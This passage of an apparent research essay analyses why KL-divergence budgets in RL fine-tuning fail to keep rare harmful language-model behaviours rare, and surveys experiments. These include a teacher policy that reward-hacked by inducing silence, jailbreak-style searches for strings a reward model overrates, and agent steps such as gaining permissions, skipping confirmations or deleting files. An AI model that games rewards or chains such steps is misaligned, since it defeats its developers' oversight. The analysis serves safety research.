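
The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed beta, training is more likely to send both the reward and the KL divergence to infinity than to settle on a policy with almost no divergence. They are more pessimistic about KL caps and adaptive targets. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Within a fixed budget, making the exploits more extreme means giving up either quality or frequency. Once most of the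 reward comes from exploits, giving up quality loses much less reward than giving up frequency.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A reward model with a finite context window has a finite number of possible inputs, so its reward has a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

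They examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, they also searched for token strings that Starling scored highly, using an automated method adapted from chatbot jailbreaking.

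The highest-scoring string earned a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7, which is a probability of about 10^−582. If a policy used that string 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its KL divergence would be 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01), or 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. As Kwa and colleagues note, conditioning Llama on high reward would raise the average far more for the same divergence. With 13.35 nats, a policy could always produce outputs whose reward is in the top 1/630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs.

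An exploit therefore takes little KL divergence to make common only if the reference model gives it a reasonable probability. It can take hundreds of nats to make a string common if no sane writer would produce it, but at most 21 for a fluent, harmful response that the reference model gives once in a billion times. The search also estimated the KL divergence for only one string, and a whole class of exploits could be far more probable and so need far less.

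Kwa and colleagues also tested the theorem in training, using a reward they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. They took a reward model's score as true quality and added an error term that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained Pythia 1B with an adaptive beta and a KL target of 0.5. Early on, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the measured reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues say clipping the reward would have prevented this.

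Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the theorem but replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which puts more weight on large density ratios. They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average reward for some heavy-tailed distributions. The proof covers tails such as exp(−√t), but not power laws such as 1/t².

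A test of the idea used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reward scores raised to powers of up to 10, which kept the scores in the same order but stretched out the extremes. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. Under a KL penalty with stretched rewards, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi orders from 2 to 10, they typically rose and leveled off.

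Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a second experiment with unmodified rewards, in which they trained a policy to find token strings that fool a reward model, including nonsensical ones. Under the KL penalty, the policy's rewards had a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. This is compatible with the light tails found by Kwa and colleagues, who sampled random tokens and ordinary model output rather than output from a policy trained to fool the reward model.

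Both experiments kept beta at 1 for every order. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same beta restrains the policy at least as much, and some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. The experiments also measured average scores, so we can't tell from them how often any particular rare behavior occurred.

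## What happens to the budget over long outputs, many prompts and repeated training?

The KL requirements so far are for one whole output, given one prompt and measured from one fixed reference. The KL reported for a real training run is often an average over tokens or prompts, or is measured from a reference that has changed. In each case, the reported KL can be small even when the policy has moved far from the original.

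### Adding up the tokens

Because token probabilities multiply, the log density ratio of a text is the sum of the log density ratios of its tokens. Averaging over texts from the new policy gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(policy || reference) = sum over positions t of the average KL between the two next-token distributions at t

The average at each position is over prefixes that the new policy generates. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a method for steering a frozen model during generation.

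An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20.7 nats over 2,072 tokens, enough to make a one-in-a-billion behavior certain. Two very different policies can both average about 0.01 nats per token over that length. One could choose between two equally good words at every token, picking the first 57 percent of the time where the reference picks it 50 percent of the time. Another could open every session with a disk-erasing command that the reference gives once in a billion sessions, then continue exactly as the reference would.

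Of all the policies that make an event certain, the conditioned policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Let h be the chance, under the reference, that the finished output will be in the event, given the text so far. The conditioned policy multiplies the reference's probability for each next token by the value of h after that token, divided by the value before it. When we add the logs of these ratios over the whole text, everything cancels except the first and last values of h, which are p and 1, so the total is log(1/p) for every output. The divergence builds up where the text makes the event more likely, and once the event is certain, the remaining tokens add nothing. Similarly, in the teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the first few silent replies used a large part of the KL budget, and further silence added few nats.

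Part of an agent's transcript comes from its environment, such as command results or a user's replies. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy took it, so these parts have a density ratio of 1 and add nothing to the sum. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) states the chain rule as a sum over the agent's own choices. A single changed command therefore counts only once, however much it alters the rest of the episode.

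Recent training runs allow very long outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, and *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes training command-line agents on sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. Spread over those maximum lengths, 20.7 nats averages 0.0006 and 0.0003 nats per token, respectively.

Long episodes also contain more opportunities for the behavior, which reduces the KL divergence needed to make it happen at least once. The agents in *Tmax* can make up to 64 tool calls per episode. If each call independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of being destructive under the reference, an episode with 64 calls would contain a destructive call about once in 16 million times. Guaranteeing at least one destructive call would then take 16.6 nats, instead of the 20.7 needed with a single call.

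Some recipes build the per-token average into the training objective. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model to design catalytic materials, averages its KL estimate over the length of the sequence and calls the result equivalent to an estimate for the sampled sequence. For a 1,000-token sequence, the average is a thousand times smaller than the sequence estimate. In the loss, the reward multiplies a log-probability that is also averaged over length, so reward and penalty stay in proportion. A recipe that averaged only the KL term would effectively divide beta by the length. On a 1,000-token output, a beta of 0.1 would then act like 0.0001, and a one-in-a-billion behavior would need a reward advantage of only 0.002, instead of 2.07, to reach a probability of one half.

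A penalty that treats each token separately can also miss part of the whole-output divergence. Entesari and colleagues show that the exact gradient of that divergence includes how changing the probabilities at one token affects the divergence both at that token and at later tokens, because the change leads to different text. A loss that differentiates each token's KL on its own leaves out the effect on later tokens, so it doesn't discourage a token that leads to text where the policy diverges further.

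Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence instead of KL per token. I think this is right, and it takes almost no extra work, since the sample code in Lambert's lecture already sums the log-probability differences over the tokens of each output.

### Averaging over prompts

KL budgets usually limit the average divergence over prompts, weighted by how common each prompt is, as in the formulation by Aouad and colleagues. Suppose a policy makes a one-in-a-billion behavior certain on one prompt in a thousand and matches the reference on all the others. Its average KL is 0.001 × 20.7, or 0.021 nats, slightly less than that of the harmless "shifted" policy in the laptop example, which only recommended emptying the trash a little more often.

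The smallest KL divergence that gives the same overall frequency is 0.013 nats, which comes from showing the behavior in a thousandth of the responses to every prompt. It takes only another 0.008 nats to concentrate the behavior on particular prompts, so that anyone who sends one of them gets it every time. With an average budget of 10 nats, the behavior could be certain on 48 percent of prompts.

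The *Tmax* training set has 13,565 tasks. If they are all equally common, making the behavior certain on one of them adds 0.0015 nats to the average divergence. The average covers only the prompts used to calculate it, so it doesn't limit the divergence on a prompt that never came up in training.

The same thing can happen partway through an output. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no limit on whole-output KL can bound the divergence at the worst point in the text. The proof uses two policies that differ by one nat in a single context and agree everywhere else. The whole-output KL then equals the probability of reaching that context, which can be as small as we like. The paper takes the KL in the opposite direction from the one used here, but the example works in both directions because the two policies reach the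 context equally often. For an agent, the context might be a certain phrase on a web page. If the phrase turns up in one episode in a million, making the behavior certain whenever the phrase appears adds about 0.00002 nats.

Cohen and colleagues' formal definition of a KL constraint avoids this problem by taking the largest divergence over every possible sequence of observations, so a departure counts in full even if the observation that triggers it is rare. Under a 10-nat limit of this kind, the one-in-a-billion behavior could still reach 52 percent after the trigger phrase, but it couldn't become certain. A developer can't check this limit by sampling because there are far too many possible observations to try.

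### Moving the reference

Suppose training has two stages, and the second measures its KL from the policy the first produced. The first stage raises a one-in-a-billion behavior to 10 percent, which takes 1.75 nats. The behavior's reference probability is now 10 percent, so making it certain in the second stage takes log 10, or 2.30 nats. The two stages add up to about 4 nats, but the final policy is 20.7 nats from the original.

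To see where the other 16.7 nats went, we can split the log density ratio between the final and original policies at the middle one:

KL(final || original) = KL(final || middle) + average over the final policy's outputs of log( middle(y) / original(y) )

Outputs in the event have a log density ratio of 18.4 between the middle and original policies. This ratio had a weight of 0.1 in the first stage's KL, because only a tenth of the middle policy's outputs were in the event. It has full weight in the final policy's KL from the original, because all of the final policy's outputs are in the event. Adding the second stage's KL of 2.3 gives a total of 2.3 + 18.4 = 20.7.

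Smaller stages make the discrepancy larger. In the next table, each stage is limited to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the previous stage's policy, and all of it goes toward making the behavior more common.

| Stage | Probability of the behavior | KL from the previous stage | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.10 | 7.7 |
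| 5 | 63% | 0.10 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 83% | 0.10 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 97% | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| 8 | Certain | 0.03 | 20.7 |

The eight stages add up to 0.73 nats, and more stages would lower the total. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the change, so doubling the number of stages quarters the KL of each one and roughly halves the total. For a large number of stages N, the total is about π²/(2N) nats, or 4.9/N, which goes to zero as N grows.

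Density ratios don't have this loophole, because they multiply. The first of the two stages made the behavior 100 million times as likely and the second made it 10 times as likely, and the logs of these factors, 18.4 and 2.3, add up to 20.7. If every stage has a density-ratio cap of C, then k stages together have a cap of C^k. With C at 10, a one-in-a-billion behavior needs at least nine stages to become certain. A developer can therefore add up the max-divergence limits of all the stages and get a valid limit on the distance from the original. (Caps on single tokens multiply over the length of an output in the same way.)

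Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example, without reinforcement learning, of how KL fails to add up. In their example, a trusted person never takes some action, a model trained to imitate the person takes it with a tiny probability, and the new policy is a copy of the imitator. The person's KL from the imitator is tiny and the new policy's KL from the imitator is zero, but the new policy's KL from the person is infinite.

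Suppose training uses a KL penalty with coefficient beta instead of a budget. The best policy for one stage is then the tilted reference, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/beta) and renormalizes. If this policy becomes the next reference, and the reward and beta stay the same, the next stage multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages the factor is exp(k × reward/beta), the same as for a single stage with a penalty of beta/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for training with "reference resets". *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), which applies statistical physics to agents, also uses each round's best policy as the next round's reference, at a fixed penalty.

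With a reward advantage of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, one stage of training raises a one-in-a-billion behavior to about one in 7 million, which looks very safe. The behavior then appears in one in 45,000 outputs after the second stage, 0.3 percent after the third, 33 percent after the fourth and 98.6 percent after the fifth. Beta stays the same throughout, and no stage uses more than about 1.3 nats of KL divergence.

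### What recent recipes do

Recent recipes usually give beta and the maximum output length, but not the resulting KL over the whole output. Exceptions are the targets of 6 and 10 nats set by Ziegler and colleagues, and the budgets of 10 and 20 nats for 256-token transcripts in Cohen and colleagues' teacher experiment. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token, but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that also stopped the agent from learning anything. They then designed a policy that can't exceed its budget, and raised the budget gradually during training.

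Other developers reset the reference. The *DeepSeek-R1* team used a beta of 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes eight successive runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a beta of 0.0001. The NVIDIA team reset the reference several times, usually when validation scores dropped or stopped improving. They found that without resets the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates, and that a fixed reference penalizes useful changes along with harmful ones. After a reset, the measured KL starts again from zero.

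The resets probably removed little protection, because a KL penalty with a beta this small provided little to begin with. If rewards entered the objective unscaled, a reward advantage of 0.002 would again raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion behavior to one half, even if the reference never moved. The NVIDIA recipe rescales rewards within each group of answers, so the real threshold would differ. Resets matter more with the larger betas common in RLHF.

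Resets can improve average quality. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a stronger reward model as the judge. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries beat the human-written ones 78 percent of the time, up from 62 percent, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve. They also compared a beta of 0.3 with resets against a beta of 0.06 without, which should have the same best policy after five stages. The training reward was similar, but the judge's score was much higher with resets. They attribute this to resets leading training to regions where the reward model is more accurate. None of these tests measured how often a rare behavior occurred.

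Keeping the original reference but lowering beta at each stage, to beta/2, then beta/3 and so on, gives the same best policy as resetting the reference. In their test, lowering beta did better than keeping it constant but not as well as resetting.

Many recipes end up with no KL penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, starts with a penalty weight (beta) of 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes the penalty after 80. The early penalty is meant to keep the model's answers varied. In a run with no penalty, the answers' entropy, a measure of variety, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy leveled off sooner. Lambert shows a run on OLMo 2 7B with beta at zero, in which the KL from the reference rises and then fluctuates over about a million episodes while the reward climbs. He considers this KL curve healthy. Ackermann and colleagues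 report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were also trained without a penalty. They list Kimi K2 among the models that kept it, which contradicts Lambert's account.

Recipes for agents now often replace the penalty with a limit on how far the policy can drift from the one that generated the latest batch of training data. For example, Ivison and colleagues leave a token out of the update if its probabilities under the two policies differ too much. Lambert explains that this drift causes training to break down in long agent episodes. In *Tmax*, training was stable when episodes had fewer than 5 assistant turns and grew more unstable once they had more than 10.

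A limit of this type is an extreme case of a moving reference, since the reference changes every few updates. It restricts how fast the policy moves but not how far it ends up from where it started. *Tmax* runs normally last 500 steps, which would be enough to make a one-in-a-billion behavior certain if every step favored that behavior and moved the policy by only 0.00002 nats in whole-output KL.

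Developers who reset or drop the reference can still keep a copy of the original model and measure the whole-output KL from it, which takes one extra pass over each sampled output. In their summarization experiments, Ackermann and colleagues plot the judge's score against the KL from the initial model, even for runs with resets.

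## Have trained models made rare behaviors common, and can training find them?

A KL budget of 10 or 20 nats allows policies that make rare behaviors common, but training still has to find one. In one experiment, reinforcement learning within a fixed KL budget made an odd behavior common, but we don't know how rare it was before training. In another, the researchers knew the starting probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, but they used a stronger training signal than ordinary reinforcement learning has.

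### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues set up a text conversation between a teacher and a student. The Mixtral 8x7B base model, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines. The same model wrote the teacher's lines, but with its next-token probabilities adjusted by a small network trained with reinforcement learning. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. The reference policy was unadjusted Mixtral writing the teacher's lines.

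The budget was 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. At each token, the network set what fraction of the remaining budget to use, starting from about a sixteenth. The program then mixed the network's distribution with Mixtral's in whatever proportion gave that much divergence. After drawing a token, it subtracted the log of the token's density ratio from the remaining budget, so the budget shrank if the policy had made that token more likely and grew if the policy had made it less likely.

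The policy exploited a flaw in the reward. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the student tends to say nothing when the teacher says nothing. These silent exchanges are also very short. If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 8, a conversation has room for about six ordinary exchanges, which can earn at most 6 in total, or 32 silent ones, which earn 16.

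With a budget of 20 nats, only the first few silences used much KL, because Mixtral gave further silence a high probability once the transcript was full of it. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and used KL only once. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the policy couldn't reliably keep the student silent even though it used almost the whole budget.

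GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with less training pressure. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat policy | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20-nat policy | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy over 20-nat policy | 82.3% | 85.7% |

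Cohen and colleagues also retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence available per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. By this measure, the smaller per-token budget did not make the teacher more like Mixtral.

If the 20-nat teacher had been silent in every conversation, Mixtral would have to produce such conversations with a probability of at least e^−20, or about one in 485 million. The actual probability could be much higher, because a model trained on a lot of messy web text might produce a run of empty lines fairly often, and Cohen and colleagues don't report how often Mixtral does so on its own. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can use a small KL budget efficiently to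 produce a behavior nobody wanted, but weak evidence that it can make a one-in-a-billion behavior common.

The experiment was also small, with one task, three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a well-optimized policy does, but the run should count as a failure when measuring how reliably training finds such a strategy.

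### Why an imitator leaves room for simple behavior

Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment to illustrate a theorem about references that imitate a trusted person. The theorem's idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that might be generating the person's actions. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits) and updates the weights as it receives more of the person's actions.

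For any program that predicts the person well, there is a longer program that behaves identically until a particular event first happens, and pursues the reward from then on. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so data about the person can't change the ratio of their weights before then.

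Since every program has a reward-seeking twin of this kind, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight when the event occurs. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a true reward-seeker would give it. A policy that imitates until the event and pursues the reward afterwards has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over its lifetime. The bound holds for each sequence of actions, not only on average, so a density-ratio cap of 2^Δ or more, measured from the imitator, would also permit this switch.

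More data about the person barely helps. With more data, the simplest events will already have happened, so the trigger has to be a little more complicated. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

The weak point is the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of it small because it covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. But even a 100-character program, at 8 bits per character, is 800 bits, or 555 nats. Under the theorem, the bound doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life and hardly grows with the amount of training data, but it could still be far above 20 nats.

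Mixtral is also not a Solomonoff inductor, and Cohen and colleagues say the experiment supports only part of their argument. The base model did give a simple behavior enough probability for training to exploit. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of the person it imitates, and the leftover probability is the chance that it asks that person for help. If one of the plausible models is accurate, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so any policy within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of the person. Building such an imitator for language models is an open problem. It would also fix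 only errors of imitation, and a KL budget would still allow the person's own rare actions to become common.

### Raising events of known probability

Yang and colleagues' method for measuring rare outputs, Iterative Unalignment, begins by training a copy of the model to produce the output often. They tested it on 319 events whose original probability they knew, using two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

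For most of the events, the model continues a prompt such as "Once upon a time" for 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the continuation. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could check the answer. At every position, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, including those it almost never produces. Adding up the target token's probabilities along ordinary samples, stopping if the token appears, gives an accurate estimate of how likely it is to appear, even if no sample contains it.

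They trained a separate copy of the model for each event, on 38,400 outputs (300 batches of 128). The training raised the target token's average log-probability across all positions, while a KL penalty kept the copy close to the original. The table shows five events on GPT-2 Small with 10-token continuations. The last column gives the smallest KL divergence that could produce the new frequency, calculated with the two-outcome formula. The copies' actual divergence was higher because they also changed in other ways.

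| Target token | Original probability | Frequency after training | Minimum KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 1 in 1,600 | 62% | 3.9 |
| atten | 1 in 87,000 | 17% | 1.4 |
| iminary | 1 in 560,000 | 31% | 3.5 |
| sembly | 1 in 8.5 million | 35% | 4.9 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1 in 69 million | 26% | 4.2 |

The last token became 18 million times as likely. Even rarer events became common enough to sample. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, Yang and colleagues made each estimate of an event's probability from only 128 outputs of the trained copy. On average, 95 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. They count the error as infinite if the event never appears in the 128 outputs, so at least 95 percent of these batches must have contained the event. For that to happen, each event must have appeared in at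 least about 2 percent of outputs.

The KL penalty didn't prevent any of this, but the experiment didn't test whether it could. Yang and colleagues adjusted the penalty's strength during training to stop the copy from settling on one or two ways of producing the event, and relaxed it when it interfered with training. They do show that a few hundred updates can bring a real network reasonably close to the low-KL policies that the formula describes. The sample outputs they print are mostly ordinary story openings that happen to contain the target.

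In the same paper, Yang and colleagues tested a more ordinary method, with less encouraging results. They ranked each batch by the same score and trained the model to make the best 15 percent of outputs more likely, instead of following the gradient of the target token's probability. Both methods used the same number of training outputs. "Mere" became only 1.6 times as frequent, while "atten" and "iminary" each appeared once in 64,000 fresh outputs.

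The gradient can raise the probability of a token that has never appeared, because the model already gives that token some probability at each position. Reinforcing finished outputs only promotes what they contain. Reinforcement learning is closer to this second method, which failed, because it usually has a score for a finished text and no direct access to the probability of the behavior itself. The comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning can do, though, because the failed method was limited by giving more weight to outputs that were likely under the original model. When Yang and colleagues removed those weights, the model concentrated too heavily on the few high-scoring outputs that had already appeared.

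### The cost of finding a one-in-a-billion behavior

A behavior can therefore take few nats to make common but a very large number of outputs to find. A yes-or-no reward gives training no signal until the behavior first appears, which takes 1/p outputs on average. As Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, the usual algorithms directly change the probability of an output only if the model samples it. Otherwise, its probability can change only as a side effect, through generalization from similar outputs or because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

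Suppose each time a one-in-a-billion behavior appears, training multiplies its odds by 2.72, which is a generous step. The first occurrence takes a billion outputs on average, the second takes another 370 million, and the third another 135 million. Reaching a probability of one half takes about 1.6 billion outputs in all.

Rarity is therefore a much bigger obstacle to finding a behavior than to making it certain within a KL budget. A behavior that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many samples to find, but only 6.9 more nats to make certain. With a strict yes-or-no reward and no other source of information, a developer can reasonably expect that ordinary training will never find a one-in-a-billion behavior, however large the KL budget.

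If training makes a behavior common and it stays common, reading ten outputs would reveal it. But there may be little warning before it becomes common. In the example above, the odds of the behavior rise from one in a thousand to even within about 1,600 outputs, which a large run can produce in a few updates.

A behavior is harder to detect when it becomes much more frequent but stays rare. Raising its probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000 takes only 0.001 nats. A developer who reads 1,000 outputs then has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. But a service that generates a million outputs a day would produce it 100 times a day, instead of about once every three years.

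The need to sample a behavior also limits training meant to remove it. Zhao and colleagues showed this by training DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue "This man is a" with up to two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability of a continuation containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress because the model had almost stopped producing those words. They reduced it much further by training a second model to produce low-reward outputs, then lowering the probability of those outputs in the first model. So a behavior too rare for training to reinforce is usually also too rare for training to suppress, and its probability can stay near its original value throughout training.

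### Rewards along the way

The billion-output figure applies when only the full behavior is rewarded. Many behaviors consist of several steps, and the number of outputs needed to find them depends on which steps are rewarded.

Suppose an agent must make nine choices in a row, each of which the reference makes with probability 0.1, so the full sequence has a probability of one in a billion. Making one choice certain takes a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, so making all nine certain takes 20.7 nats. How the reward is arranged doesn't change that total. It does greatly change how many outputs are needed to find each reward for the first time, if the agent learns each rewarded stretch before looking for the next.

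| When reward arrives | Outputs needed to find every reward | KL to make all nine choices certain |
|---|---|---|
| After each choice | 90 | 20.7 |
| After every third choice | 3,000 | 20.7 |
| Only after the ninth | 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 |

The number of attempts an agent needs depends mainly on the longest stretch without a reward. It needs about ten attempts to find the next reward if there is one after each choice, but about a thousand for each of the three stretches if there is one only after every third choice.

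Learning one step at a time uses a KL budget less efficiently, but the difference is too small to restore the protection. With a budget of 10 nats, the most efficient policy makes all nine choices together in 52 percent of episodes and otherwise behaves normally. An agent that learns the choices separately might divide the budget evenly, at 1.11 nats per choice, which raises the probability of each choice to 73 percent. It then makes all nine in 5.6 percent of episodes, or about one in 18, which is still 56 million times the original frequency. At that rate, training can easily find a reward for the complete sequence and reinforce the sequence as a whole.

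In the teacher experiment, a reward followed every student reply, so training could start from one empty reply and the policy didn't first have to produce an entirely silent conversation. Training lasted 6 million tokens, which is probably tens of thousands of conversations. If entirely silent conversations had been as rare as one in 485 million, chance alone would almost certainly not have produced one.

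Yang and colleagues tested a stepwise training signal on events that required three tokens in a given order, with gaps allowed. Training raised the probability of the next token needed and, once that token appeared, of the one after it. The rarest event, "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, had a probability of about one in 800,000 in the original model. Estimating that probability to within a factor of ten 95 percent of the time took 1,152 outputs from the trained model, compared with 2.4 million from the original. The gradient went through the model's own token probabilities, so this is evidence about the value of partial credit but doesn't measure what ordinary rewards achieve.

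Partial credit can arise without anyone designing it. In agent training, each step of a harmful sequence may be useful for legitimate tasks. An agent might gain a permission, skip a slow confirmation or delete files that are in the way, and earn reward each time because the task then succeeds. All the steps could become common before the agent ever combines them. In that case, the steps will appear in transcripts long before the combination does, and developers can watch for them, but only if they recognize them as steps toward something worse.

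Some behaviors have no useful intermediate steps. If the nine choices are the digits of a password, getting eight right earns no reward, and the agent again needs a billion attempts. Intermediate steps also don't help if the early ones lower the reward, because training then makes them rarer.

### How rare are harmful outputs to begin with?

How hard a behavior is for training to find depends on its probability under the reference model, so measuring that probability is useful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them into answering. They first recorded each model's answer when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

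| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A behavior that appears at least once in 10,000 samples probably occurs at a rate of around one in 10,000 or more, so making it certain takes around 9.2 nats or less. For three of the five models, most of the harmful requests therefore had a harmful answer that a 10-nat budget could make near-certain and a training run could easily find. The models are fairly small, and the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, many of the requests in the last column don't belong there.

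To measure smaller probabilities, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They also had Grok 3 rewrite each request in 25 ways that weren't meant to defeat the models' safety training. The next table gives their estimates for two requests, one asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender and the other asking how to spread xenophobic attitudes. The figures in brackets are the nats of KL divergence needed to make a harmful answer certain.

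| Request and model | Original wording | Most harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion (26.0) | 0.15% (6.5) |
| Gender, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 in 7 million (15.8) | 0.14% (6.6) |
| Xenophobia, Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million (13.9) | 19% (1.7) |
| Xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 in 7.7 million (15.9) | 28% (1.3) |
| Xenophobia, Qwen2.5 7B | 1 in 5,000 (8.5) | 45% (0.8) |

The very small values are uncertain because Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which can't confirm anything much below one in 10,000. The estimate will also be too low if the altered model misses some of the ways the original would give a harmful answer. The larger values are more reliable, since ordinary sampling from the most harmful rewrites agreed with the estimates.

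Even allowing for large errors in these estimates, the differences between wordings matter for whether training can find a rare behavior. Phi-4 would need about 200 billion attempts to produce one harmful answer to the original wording of the gender request, but about 700 on the most harmful rewrite. Training uses many prompts, so it can find a behavior on the prompts where it is most common. If the resulting change in the model carries over to other wordings, training doesn't have to find the behavior on the wording where it was rarest. These measurements don't show how far the change carries over, which will depend on the behavior and the model.

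*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied how the highest probability of a harmful response grows with the number of queries. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that Claude models would respond with harmful instructions. They found that log(1/p), where p is the probability on the worst of n queries, falls roughly as a power of n. log(1/p) is also the KL divergence, in nats, needed to make the behavior certain on that query. For example, if it is 10 nats for the worst of 1,000 queries and 8 for the worst of 10,000, the power law predicts 6.4 for the worst of 100,000. The probability would then rise from one in 22,000 to one in 3,000 and then one in 600.

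Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86 percent of their forecasts for harmful instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these probabilities were for one fixed sentence of instructions, or a telltale keyword within it, because a model's probability for a given text is quick to compute. The behavior as a whole is more probable than any fixed sentence, since a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the keyword, and the highest probabilities often followed the same pattern.

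## Which measures of distance keep a rare behavior rare?

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a one-in-a-billion behavior can reach 52 percent of outputs, while a 10-nat limit on max-divergence keeps it below one output in 45,000. The next table shows the highest probability this behavior can reach within each budget under these two measures and three others.

| Budget in nats | Forward KL | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 10 | Max-divergence |
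|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 5.9% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 370 million |
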